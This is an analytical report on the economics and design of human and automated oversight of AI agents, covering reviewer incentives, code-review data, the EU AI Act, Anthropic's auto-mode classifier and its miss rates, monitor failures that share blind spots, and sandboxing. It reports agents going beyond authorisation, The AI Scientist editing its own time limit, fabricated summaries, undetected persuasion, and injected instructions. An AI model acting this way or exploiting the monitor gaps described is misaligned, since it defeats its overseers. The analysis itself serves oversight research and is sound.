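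Yin and colleagues propose paying reviewers for each planted error they catch. If the company plants errors in 2 percent of reviews and pays \$100 for each one caught, looking properly earns a reviewer an extra \$1 per review on average, however rare real errors are. Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted errors without looking, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes. They tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but assumed how reviewers would respond to pay rather than observing it.

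*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers some evidence that incentives matter. In the study, redesigned incentives improved the performance of people working with AI but also increased their mental load, so they completed fewer tasks. A company that pays for more careful review should therefore expect fewer reviews per person.

An AI system with predictable weaknesses would also make vigilance cheaper, according to the Wharton article. If all the harmful actions in the forty-agent company fell within a known 5 percent of the total, 4 percent of the actions in that group would be harmful. The bonus for a right result would fall from \$1,000 to \$50, and the reviewers would have only 100 actions a day to read.

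### A company that doubled its output

Software companies keep records of code review, so researchers can see how it changes when output grows quickly. A developer usually submits changes as a pull request, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

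By April 2026, active developers were writing an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure. That comparison covers the 564 developers with at least three active months. He et al.'s main estimate of the effect of AI use itself is smaller, about 1.5 times.

The company's total output of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review, and human review became thinner:

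| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Only silent human approval | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total tripled, these shares imply roughly nine times as many pull requests that no other person had reviewed. The number with a written human comment rose much less, by about two-thirds.

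Two measures of quality barely changed. The share of pull requests that the company merged drifted down from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that reversed earlier changes (reverts) fell slightly. The missing human reviews may have been catching very little, in which case the company was right to save the effort. But we can't tell from these measures, because a company can keep its merge rate high by approving more readily. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and people were looking at less of the code.

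He and colleagues had no data on outages, security flaws or how hard the code would be to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but accept that there may be problems they couldn't see.

Reviewers seem to have treated AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9 percent more human comments. Scrutiny seems to have declined because reviewers had more to read overall. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so managers could meet it without noticing the decline.

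This is one company with a strong push to use AI, and others may have kept more of their review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations and finds that human review of pull requests without signs of AI use stayed at about 80 percent. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about eight points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed that gap, so a few prolific people may account for it.

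Open-source projects may be less careful. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little ownership of the code, who were probably less familiar with it, got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for code written without AI.

### Where the next reviewers will come from

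A company that later decides to buy more review may struggle to find people who can do it. Most experts learned to judge work by first doing it as juniors, and agents are taking over many junior tasks. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop. In their model, experience $S$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{S} = \delta E^{\gamma} M^{1-\gamma} - mS$$

where $E$ is time in education, $M$ is time in practice, $\delta$ is how quickly people learn, $m$ is how quickly their experience fades, and $\gamma$ is the relative importance of education. Education and practice multiply, so someone who never practises gains no experience, however long she studies. If $\gamma$ is 0.3, halving practice eventually reduces experience by 38 percent.

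Reviewers' experience would fade slowly. If it fades by 5 percent a year, it takes about 14 years to halve, even when nobody practises. A firm could therefore stop hiring juniors and go years without trouble finding reviewers. A firm that trains juniors may also lose them to competitors, so each firm has a reason to leave training to others.

The best evidence so far is about jobs rather than skill. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The decline was concentrated where AI replaced people's work rather than assisting it. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment among young workers in the most exposed jobs 19 percent below that of their peers. Fewer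 young people in these jobs probably means less practice, but the figures don't measure how well anyone will review agents' work in ten years.

Matthew Beane's 2019 study of robotic surgery, which Catalini and colleagues also cite, found that surgical robots left trainee surgeons with less chance to practise, and that some learned by unofficial means. These robots are quite different from AI agents, but hospitals faced a similar conflict between doing today's work efficiently and training the people who would do it later.

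Even experts who keep their jobs may lose the ability to take over from an AI system. *The Institutional Window* (2026) uses a model in which people learn mainly from the system's failures. To keep their skill constant, they have to work a share of cases themselves:

$$h = \frac{g}{\ell f + g}$$

where $f$ is the system's failure rate, $\ell$ is how quickly people learn from failures and $g$ is how quickly their skill fades. If $\ell$ is ten times $g$, people must work half the cases when the system fails 10 percent of the time, and 91 percent of cases when it fails 1 percent of the time. For radiology, the paper's own estimate is more than nine cases in ten, which would remove most of the savings from using AI. The effect disappears only if people learn as much from checking a correct answer as from diagnosing a failure.

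Catalini and colleagues expect AI to create realistic practice environments, in which a trainee might see more failures in a month than in years at work. If simulated practice works as well as they hope, the supply of reviewers may not shrink much. But somebody has to pay for the simulations, whereas juniors used to learn while doing work the firm needed anyway.

### What the law asks of human oversight

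Lawmakers can require oversight that companies wouldn't choose to buy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The system's provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
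- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 adds that deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The duties for uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). For AI in products with their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. An agent that matches invoices would probably not count as high-risk, so much of the forty-agent company's work may never fall under Article 14.

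A company could also follow such rules on paper and still have poor oversight. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies expect of them. He thinks the rules can do harm, because a government agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before deployment.

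Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just a person in the process, and mentions automation bias by name. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and awareness of a problem may not change behaviour. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who had heard of security problems with agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review. Green's demand for evidence seems the right remedy, and planting errors would be one way to get that evidence. Weak oversight is better than none if the system would run anyway, but not if the promise of oversight persuades people to allow it.

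Weak oversight can also harm the overseer. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when a complex automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control. The operator protects the system by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light indicated that a valve had received the signal to close, but the valve was stuck open. Operators who relied on the light took much of the blame.

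A reviewer who approves 180 actions a day is in a similar position, because her name will be on record beside the harmful one. If blaming her satisfies customers and regulators, the company loses less from the failure and has less reason to improve its oversight. Civil law limits this somewhat, since employers usually have to pay for damage their employees carelessly cause at work.

### What could close the gap

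The company in the opening example doesn't buy reviews because it bears only 30 percent of the losses. If liability law made it pay for all the harm its agents caused, a \$2 review would save it \$5. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) suggests that a court could already hold a deployer liable under existing law for negligent supervision of its agents.

Liability works only if it changes what deployers do. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh) compares making an AI's developer liable with making its operator liable, and finds that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system. Operators may still not monitor if victims can't trace the harm to a particular agent, or if the operator is a small company that could never pay for the damage.

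Deployers may also trust their agents too much. Even a company that bore every loss would value a review at \$1, and not buy it, if it thought harmful actions were five times rarer than they are. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* models how an AI manufacturer and a user should share liability when the user may overestimate the system's accuracy. Giving the manufacturer a share makes sense if it knows the true error rate better than the user and can do more to reduce it.

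Insurance could help or make the problem worse. A company whose insurer pays for every loss has little reason to review its agents' work, unless its premium depends on how well it does that. An insurer could offer a discount to companies whose reviewers catch a high share of planted errors, so good oversight would save them money before any accident occurred. To set such prices, insurers need data on how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs. Catalini and colleagues therefore want standard incident reports and records of agents' actions that outsiders can audit.

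Reputation gives companies the strongest reason to pay for oversight when customers can see a failure and leave. A bank that sends payments to the wrong accounts will hear about it quickly. But a company whose agents leak small pieces of personal data may never lose a customer over it, because nobody can tell where the data came from.

Cheaper verification may be the most promising remedy, since it doesn't depend on courts, insurers or customers. A company that bears only 30 percent of the losses saves \$1.50 with each review, which doesn't cover the \$2 cost. If a better display of each action cut that cost to \$1, the company would gain \$0.50 per review. A tool that raised the detection rate from 50 to 80 percent would also make review worthwhile, because a \$2 review would then save the company \$2.40. Automated review is cheaper still, though it may miss the same mistakes the agents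 miss.

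## Competing ways to spend scarce human attention

Even with more efficient tools, the forty-agent company's two reviewers would have only 720 minutes of attention a day between them. The company could use that time for better approvals, or it could reduce the time needed by leaving routine review to AI, making mistakes less damaging, or running fewer agents. Most deployments combine these approaches, but their supporters disagree about which should come first.

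### Fewer and better approvals

Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep approving work, but less often and in larger pieces. The best argument for this is that people know what they wanted. A command that deletes old branches of code may be what the user meant or a serious mistake, and no one can tell which from the command alone.

An agent can submit a plan for review before it starts, or it can finish a unit of work and show all the changes together, which Mitchell and colleagues call batch review. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, so plans seem to get more attention. Plans also save time. Reading a plan that covers ten actions might take three minutes, while reviewing the actions separately might take 20.

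But the agent may not follow the plan, so a company that approves plans still needs another way to catch departures from them. In the invoice example, "match every invoice to a delivery record and list the exceptions" is a sensible plan, and the agent went wrong only while carrying it out, when it skipped 12 records. Batch review could reveal the skipped records, but it comes after the agent has acted, so it suits changes to a file better than payments.

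Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. This slows reviews down. If each took five minutes instead of two, the two reviewers could do 144 a day instead of 360. To catch as many errors in total, they would have to catch two and a half times as large a share of the errors in the cases they review, which is impossible if they already catch half. The method therefore suits a few high-stakes decisions, such as a large payment to a new supplier.

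A quicker option is to ask the reviewer what she is assuming when she approves. If she answers "the goods arrived", she has a reason to open the delivery record. But after a hundred such questions, she may type the same answer without looking.

### Planted errors at airports and in offices

Airports have long used planted errors to keep screeners alert. Threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener whether she caught the fake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that many countries require the system, and that screeners whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take remedial training.

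Planted threats could help because they make targets less rare and because screeners otherwise get almost no feedback. The paper on probe trials describes visual search experiments in which a similar method had a benefit. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* states only that the feedback could improve detection at airports. The case for using planted errors to measure detection is stronger than the case for using them to improve it.

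Unlike a gun, which has a recognisable shape, a harmful action by an agent may look exactly like a good one until someone opens another record. Reviewers could get better at spotting planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any measure of reviewers' behaviour can become a target, and that it is also a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. They suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining.

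Hospitals have a related problem with software that warns doctors about drug interactions. Doctors who see many unimportant warnings learn to dismiss them, so adding another warning can make the existing ones less useful. The same is probably true of approval prompts.

Deployers can test agents as well as people. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking an agent to summarise a file that has been deliberately deleted. An honest agent will report that it can't. If the agent returns a fluent summary instead, the deployer learns that it fabricates summaries, which might never become clear from reading its ordinary ones.

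### Automated review with people handling exceptions

The first argument for automated review is the volume of actions to check. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal paper, argues that overseeing such systems while they operate is "only really possible through automation". An automated check can read every action in seconds and doesn't tire. Anthropic has made such a check the default in its coding agent. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

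Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, explains how the check works. It skips actions that only read files, and edits inside the project, because users can review those edits through version control. A fast filter examines everything else and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage then reasons about whatever the filter has flagged. The post gives these error rates:

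| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, for example by using a password it found. The 17 percent miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. All 52 were actions that an Anthropic employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards, so the test leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the check may be worse at catching those.

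Based on the table, the fast filter in the forty-agent company would flag about 170 harmless actions a day and 3.7 of the four harmful ones. Two reviewers could read all of these in under six hours of combined work, but to match the second stage, they would have to catch 89 percent of the harmful actions that the filter flags. Reviewers who caught half would let more harm through than the software does.

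In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. This supports having software look for danger and ask the user only whether she meant to allow it. She can answer that better than any model can, and in less time than she would need to judge a raw command.

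When auto mode blocks an action, it usually sends the action back to the agent, which looks for a safer route. A person hears about the block if the agent asks her, or after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps interruptions rare, but it also gives the agent several chances to find a version that passes. This is safe only if the check judges later versions about as well as the first.

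### Evidence from real use and from attacks

Besides its experiment with paid testers, Anthropic reports evidence from everyday use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a ten-point scale, roughly the level of deleting rows from a live database. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other level Anthropic tested.

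This evidence is weaker than it looks. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data, and a model graded both the harm and whether the user had asked for it. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved commands by hand may have been doing riskier work.

The percentages also describe flagged sessions rather than all sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1 percent of manual sessions and 3 percent of auto mode sessions, serious harm would turn up in about 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. There is no particular reason to expect that difference in flagging, but the published percentages can't rule it out.

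The attack tests have a clearer design. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check against some of them, and Apollo then tested it on others that Anthropic had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those the old version had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. The improvement therefore seems to extend beyond the attacks Anthropic studied, although real attackers could keep adapting.

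In another test, the company Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in the material that agents read. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But even without auto mode, these attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models an average of only 0.09 percent of the time. At that rate, 720 attempts would typically produce less than one success, so the test shows mostly that the models themselves resist these attacks, and provides very little evidence about whether the check works.

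Anthropic says that auto mode users in business accounts submit about 25 percent more pull requests, though that may be because keen users adopted it first. More pull requests also mean more finished work to review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Shared blind spots

A second automated check adds little if it misses the same cases as the first. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) describes three strong models that judge a supplier payment after reading the same invoice email. If the email is a convincing forgery, three approvals may be worth little more than one. The paper found that published designs usually give every monitor the agent's whole record, including its actions, the results from its tools and often its reasoning. A company could instead have one model read the email while another looks up the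 supplier's bank details in a separate register.

Anthropic deliberately limits its check to the user's messages and the agent's actions, excluding the agent's explanations and the results from its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the check, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it. But if the agent cancels job 123, the check can't determine whether the agent looked up that number or made it up.

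*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* raises the same worry about whole industries. Financial firms increasingly rely on the same models, cloud services and data, so one fault could affect many of them at once. The paper reports that a British review recommended an AI-based system to help the country's financial regulator look for these shared risks as well as problems within single firms. If that system ran on the same models as the firms, it might miss some of the same problems they do.

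AI systems may also write the code for the monitors and logs that watch them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that these safeguards would then no longer be independent of those systems. It adds that in Google DeepMind's own tests, current models could sway people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 percent of the time. Sending hard cases to a person is therefore only a partial solution, particularly if the agent describes them to her.

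### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

The automated checker is often a cheaper model than the agent, and people may eventually be the weaker party too. Research on scalable oversight asks how a weaker overseer can still judge a stronger system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with four games between a guard and an opponent that tries to get past it. They gave each model a separate rating in each role, using the Elo system from chess. If the guard's rating is $E_G$ and the opponent's is $E_H$, the guard wins with probability

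$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A guard rated 400 points lower in the game wins about 9 percent of the time. Being 400 points weaker in general is not the same thing, because some games favour the guard. Engels and colleagues therefore worked out how skill in each game rose with general ability, for which they used ratings from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points stronger in general:

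| Game | What the guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Random play hardly ever wins the other games, so winning 10 percent of the time is poor but better than chance. These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The chain works only if every link does, so if each of three links works 80 percent of the time, the whole chain works only about half the time.

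The games are much simpler than real work, the models are from 2025 or earlier, and the opponents deceived because they were instructed to. Many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often a company's checker will fail today, but they suggest that a company shouldn't keep an old checker when it upgrades its agents.

A later paper, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), tests a way to help the weaker judge. One model answered coding and logic problems, a second model criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged whether they were right. The paper compares this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its answer and nobody criticises it. Criticism helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often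 than in consultancy and rejected right answers about as often.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding the critic also made those judges much less likely to check the answer themselves, because they treated its criticism as testimony. The pattern is only suggestive with five pairings, and all the judges were models. Automation bias gives some reason to expect that people would also check less once a second AI has given its opinion.

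Elasky and colleagues also found that one independent critique gave most of the benefit and that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A company could copy this without much effort by having a second agent state one specific reason why a payment might be wrong and link to the record that would settle it, which the reviewer would then open. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one person argued for an answer and another judged it. Many of the judges' errors arose because the person arguing had obscured the relevant evidence. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own case for its action could be misled in the same way.

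These methods remain mostly in research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI developer using such a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Making mistakes less damaging

A company that expects both people and software to miss problems can try to limit the damage those problems cause. If an agent can't access the payroll database, nobody has to catch it before it deletes the data. Such limits work equally well whether the agent makes an honest mistake, pursues the appearance of success or deliberately deceives people, as long as it can't change the limits.

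A limit may fail if the agent can change it. Passi and Singh describe an early test of The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI. When its experiments ran past a time limit, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A company should therefore set spending limits in the bank's system or another place the agents can't write to. The limits should cover the agents' combined spending as well as each agent's own.

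Narrow permissions also reduce the number of approval requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents' safety features, notes that Claude Code can ask for permission less often by running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area with restricted access to files and the network. But sandboxes take work to maintain. Anthropic says each new capability needs configuring and anything requiring network access breaks the isolation.

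Some rules are also hard to turn into permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied security rules that developers wrote in instruction files for Claude Code. A classifier estimated that the tool's built-in controls could cover 16.6 percent of them, and human labels suggested that the true share was lower. A permission can block a folder or a command, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains. For most of these security rules, the company must rely on the agent to obey or on someone to check.

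Making actions reversible can also improve the check, because the approver can see what a command did before deciding whether to allow it. *Shall We Approve?* describes Caper, a system that saves a copy of the agent's workspace, runs each command there with the network switched off, and shows an AI approver the result. Caper keeps the changes if the approver allows the command. Otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason for the rejection.

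The same command can be harmless in one project and destructive in another. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a project can define it to delete the source code. The researchers built 102 dangerous tasks and paired each with a harmless one that used the same command. When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it blocked 62 percent of the harmless tasks. When it also saw the command's effects, it blocked 1 percent, and the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell from 17.6 to 7.8 percent.

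On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent with Caper, 14.8 percent with Claude Code's auto mode and 19.7 percent with no approval at all. The comparison with auto mode is not quite fair to Anthropic, because the researchers ran auto mode with models from two other companies, one as the agent and one as the check. Agents safely completed fewer tasks with Caper (48.6 percent) than with no approval (57.4 percent), because they declined or paused more often. Approvals added little delay, typically about three seconds each.

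Being able to undo an action helps only if somebody decides to undo it. A rival system called YoloFS lets the agent see its changes afterwards and reverse them. The agent reversed something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and 33 of the 36 tasks in which it reversed nothing ended in harm. On the broader set, YoloFS did slightly worse than requiring no approval, partly because a leaked password can't be taken back.

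The researchers did not test Caper against an attacker who knew about it, and a malicious program could run harmlessly during the trial and do damage later. Caper also can't rehearse a real payment or email. The company can delay these instead, as it does with the one-hour hold on payments. The delay helps only if someone looks at the payment or an alarm draws attention to it, so a company might hold payments to new accounts for a day and release routine ones after ten minutes.

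### Running fewer agents, or slower ones

All the answers so far rely on estimates of how often a safeguard will fail. A company that doesn't trust those estimates can limit its agents to what its people can oversee. If two people can review 300 actions a day, the agents take no more than 300. This is the most cautious answer and the easiest to explain to someone outside the company.

A company can also limit the agents' speed or autonomy. Reid and colleagues recommend slowing the system when reviewers fall behind. A company could also let agents draft freely but act only when a reviewer is on duty, or add agents only after its staff have caught enough planted errors while overseeing the current number.

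*Comprehension Audits* bases the limit on human understanding. It is aimed at AI developers, whose agents now write most of their code. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, which might involve hundreds of agent runs, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI. Together, those people would need to thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and how the work was done. They would not have to explain why a model behaves as it does beyond what the field understands.

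If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. Auditors would examine only a sample, which would take far less time than reading every change. People who might have to explain their work would also have a reason to understand it. The paper cites an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

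Most of the evidence behind the proposal concerns the problem rather than whether the audits would solve it, such as a remark by the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore". Only a trial would show whether the audits restore understanding or teach people to prepare for an oral exam. Even people who understand a design can miss a fault in it.

The main objection is the competitive disadvantage. A company that runs six agents while its rival runs 40 will do much less work, and its customers may never see the mistakes it avoided. A company that limits itself alone bears the whole disadvantage, while some of the benefit goes to people outside it, which is an argument for rules that bind all competitors. For AI research, the paper mentions proposals for caps on the computing power used to improve capabilities, a required delay before a new model may help with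 research, and checkpoints based on what models can do. Such rules would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down, but somebody would have to verify that every competitor complied.

### The four answers in the forty-agent company

In this illustration, the company's agents work 320 agent-hours a day and take 2,000 actions, four of which are harmful. Reviewers catch half of the harmful actions they read. If they reviewed 360 randomly chosen actions a day for approval, one at a time, they would stop an average of 0.36 harmful actions a day.

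Suppose instead that the agents bundle their work into 200 plans a day, each taking three minutes to review, and that two of the four harmful actions are visible in a plan. The reviewers then stop one harmful action a day. Although they have time to spare, plans arrive unevenly, so in the standard queueing model a plan waits about seven minutes on average for a reviewer. Adding 20 planted errors takes only another hour of reviewing but raises the wait to about 16 minutes, because queues clear slowly when reviewers have little spare time. If agents stand idle until their plans are reviewed, the company loses 63 agent-hours a day instead of 33.

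An automated check with the error rates in Anthropic's post would stop 3.3 harmful actions and about eight harmless ones a day, leaving reviewers only 11 cases to examine. They would need to be careful, because if they mistakenly released half of the harmful actions, the number of harmful actions stopped would fall to 1.7 a day.

Suppose the company lowers the stakes by making 1,700 actions reversible and holding the other 300 for an hour while people read them all. Each group contains two harmful actions. If staff notice and undo three-quarters of the harmful reversible actions in time and catch half of the harmful held ones, they prevent lasting damage from an average of 2.5 harmful actions a day. If one hold in ten leaves an agent with nothing to do, the company loses 30 agent-hours a day.

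Finally, the company could run only six agents and review all 300 of their actions. They would take 0.6 harmful actions a day, and 0.3 would get through.

| | Reviews by people per day | Harmful actions stopped, undone or avoided, out of 4 | Agent-hours lost, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve plans, with planted errors | 220 | 1.0 | 63 |
| Automated check, people handle what it blocks | 11 | 3.3 | less than 1 |
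| Reversible actions and a one-hour hold | 300 | 2.5 | 30 |
| Six agents, every action reviewed | 300 | 3.7 | 282 |

The automated check looks like much the best value, but its estimate depends more than the others on a figure from outside the company, the 17 percent miss rate. If an agent-hour is worth $20, cutting to six agents beats the check only when the average harmful action costs more than about $15,000. That threshold drops to about $3,300 if the check misses half of the company's harmful actions instead of 17 percent. The company should therefore measure the miss rate on its own work before it relies on the check.

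Combining the answers can work better than using any single row. If the check runs first and the company makes actions reversible where it can and holds the rest, about 0.26 harmful actions a day cause lasting damage, slightly fewer than with six agents. The company keeps about nine-tenths of its output. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If reviewers and staff overlooked exactly the cases that the check had missed, the extra safeguards would add nothing, and 0.68 harmful actions a day would get through.

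### Where supporters really disagree

Few people would object to backups or to a check that costs a few cents. The disputes are about facts that current evidence doesn't settle. One of the biggest is whether people miss problems because they are bad at review or because the material they are given is mostly poor. Mitchell and colleagues blame much of the problem on design. If they are right, better displays, breaks and training could restore human judgment. Anthropic's low figure for human testers came from single commands in a work session, so it doesn't measure how well the same people would do with a clear account of each command's effects. Showing testers Caper's reports would be a good way to find out.

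Dhanorkar and colleagues note that most research on oversight uses artificial tasks or has no data, so it offers little help in choosing how to spend reviewers' attention. A company can still find out what works for its own staff. Chatrath and colleagues treat the success rate of human review as something to either measure or state openly as an assumption. A manager who measured it might find that her reviewers are good at judging payments but poor at judging code.

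People also disagree about which human behavior the software should be compared with. Anthropic's March post says that auto mode is a substantial improvement for users who skip permission prompts, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. A hospital with trained reviewers and few agents could reasonably reject an automated check that a busy software company should adopt.

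People also disagree about whether today's miss rates will last. Supporters of automated review can point to Apollo's test, in which the check improved within weeks. Sceptics can point to agents that learn what a check looks for, and to the games in which a guard did badly against a much stronger opponent. Whether the rates last probably depends on whether developers improve their checkers as fast as their agents, which outsiders cannot easily see.

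Supporters of limits also weigh harm differently. The table measures average days, on which the automated check does much better. Someone worried about a single mistake that a company or a society could not recover from will care less about the average than about whether the 17 percent includes that mistake. Reversibility doesn't resolve this either, since the worst outcomes, such as leaked medical records, tend to be impossible to undo.

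People also disagree about how automation affects reviewers' skills in the long term. If software handles everything routine, the two reviewers see only 11 cases a day and may forget what ordinary work looks like. Mitchell and colleagues, like Reid and colleagues, would have people regularly do some of the work without AI. A supporter of automation could reply that pilots maintain rarely used skills in simulators and that reviewers could do the same with old cases. In the forty-agent company, the automated check would free nearly 700 minutes of review a day, which is ample time for practice if managers don't cut the reviewers' jobs.
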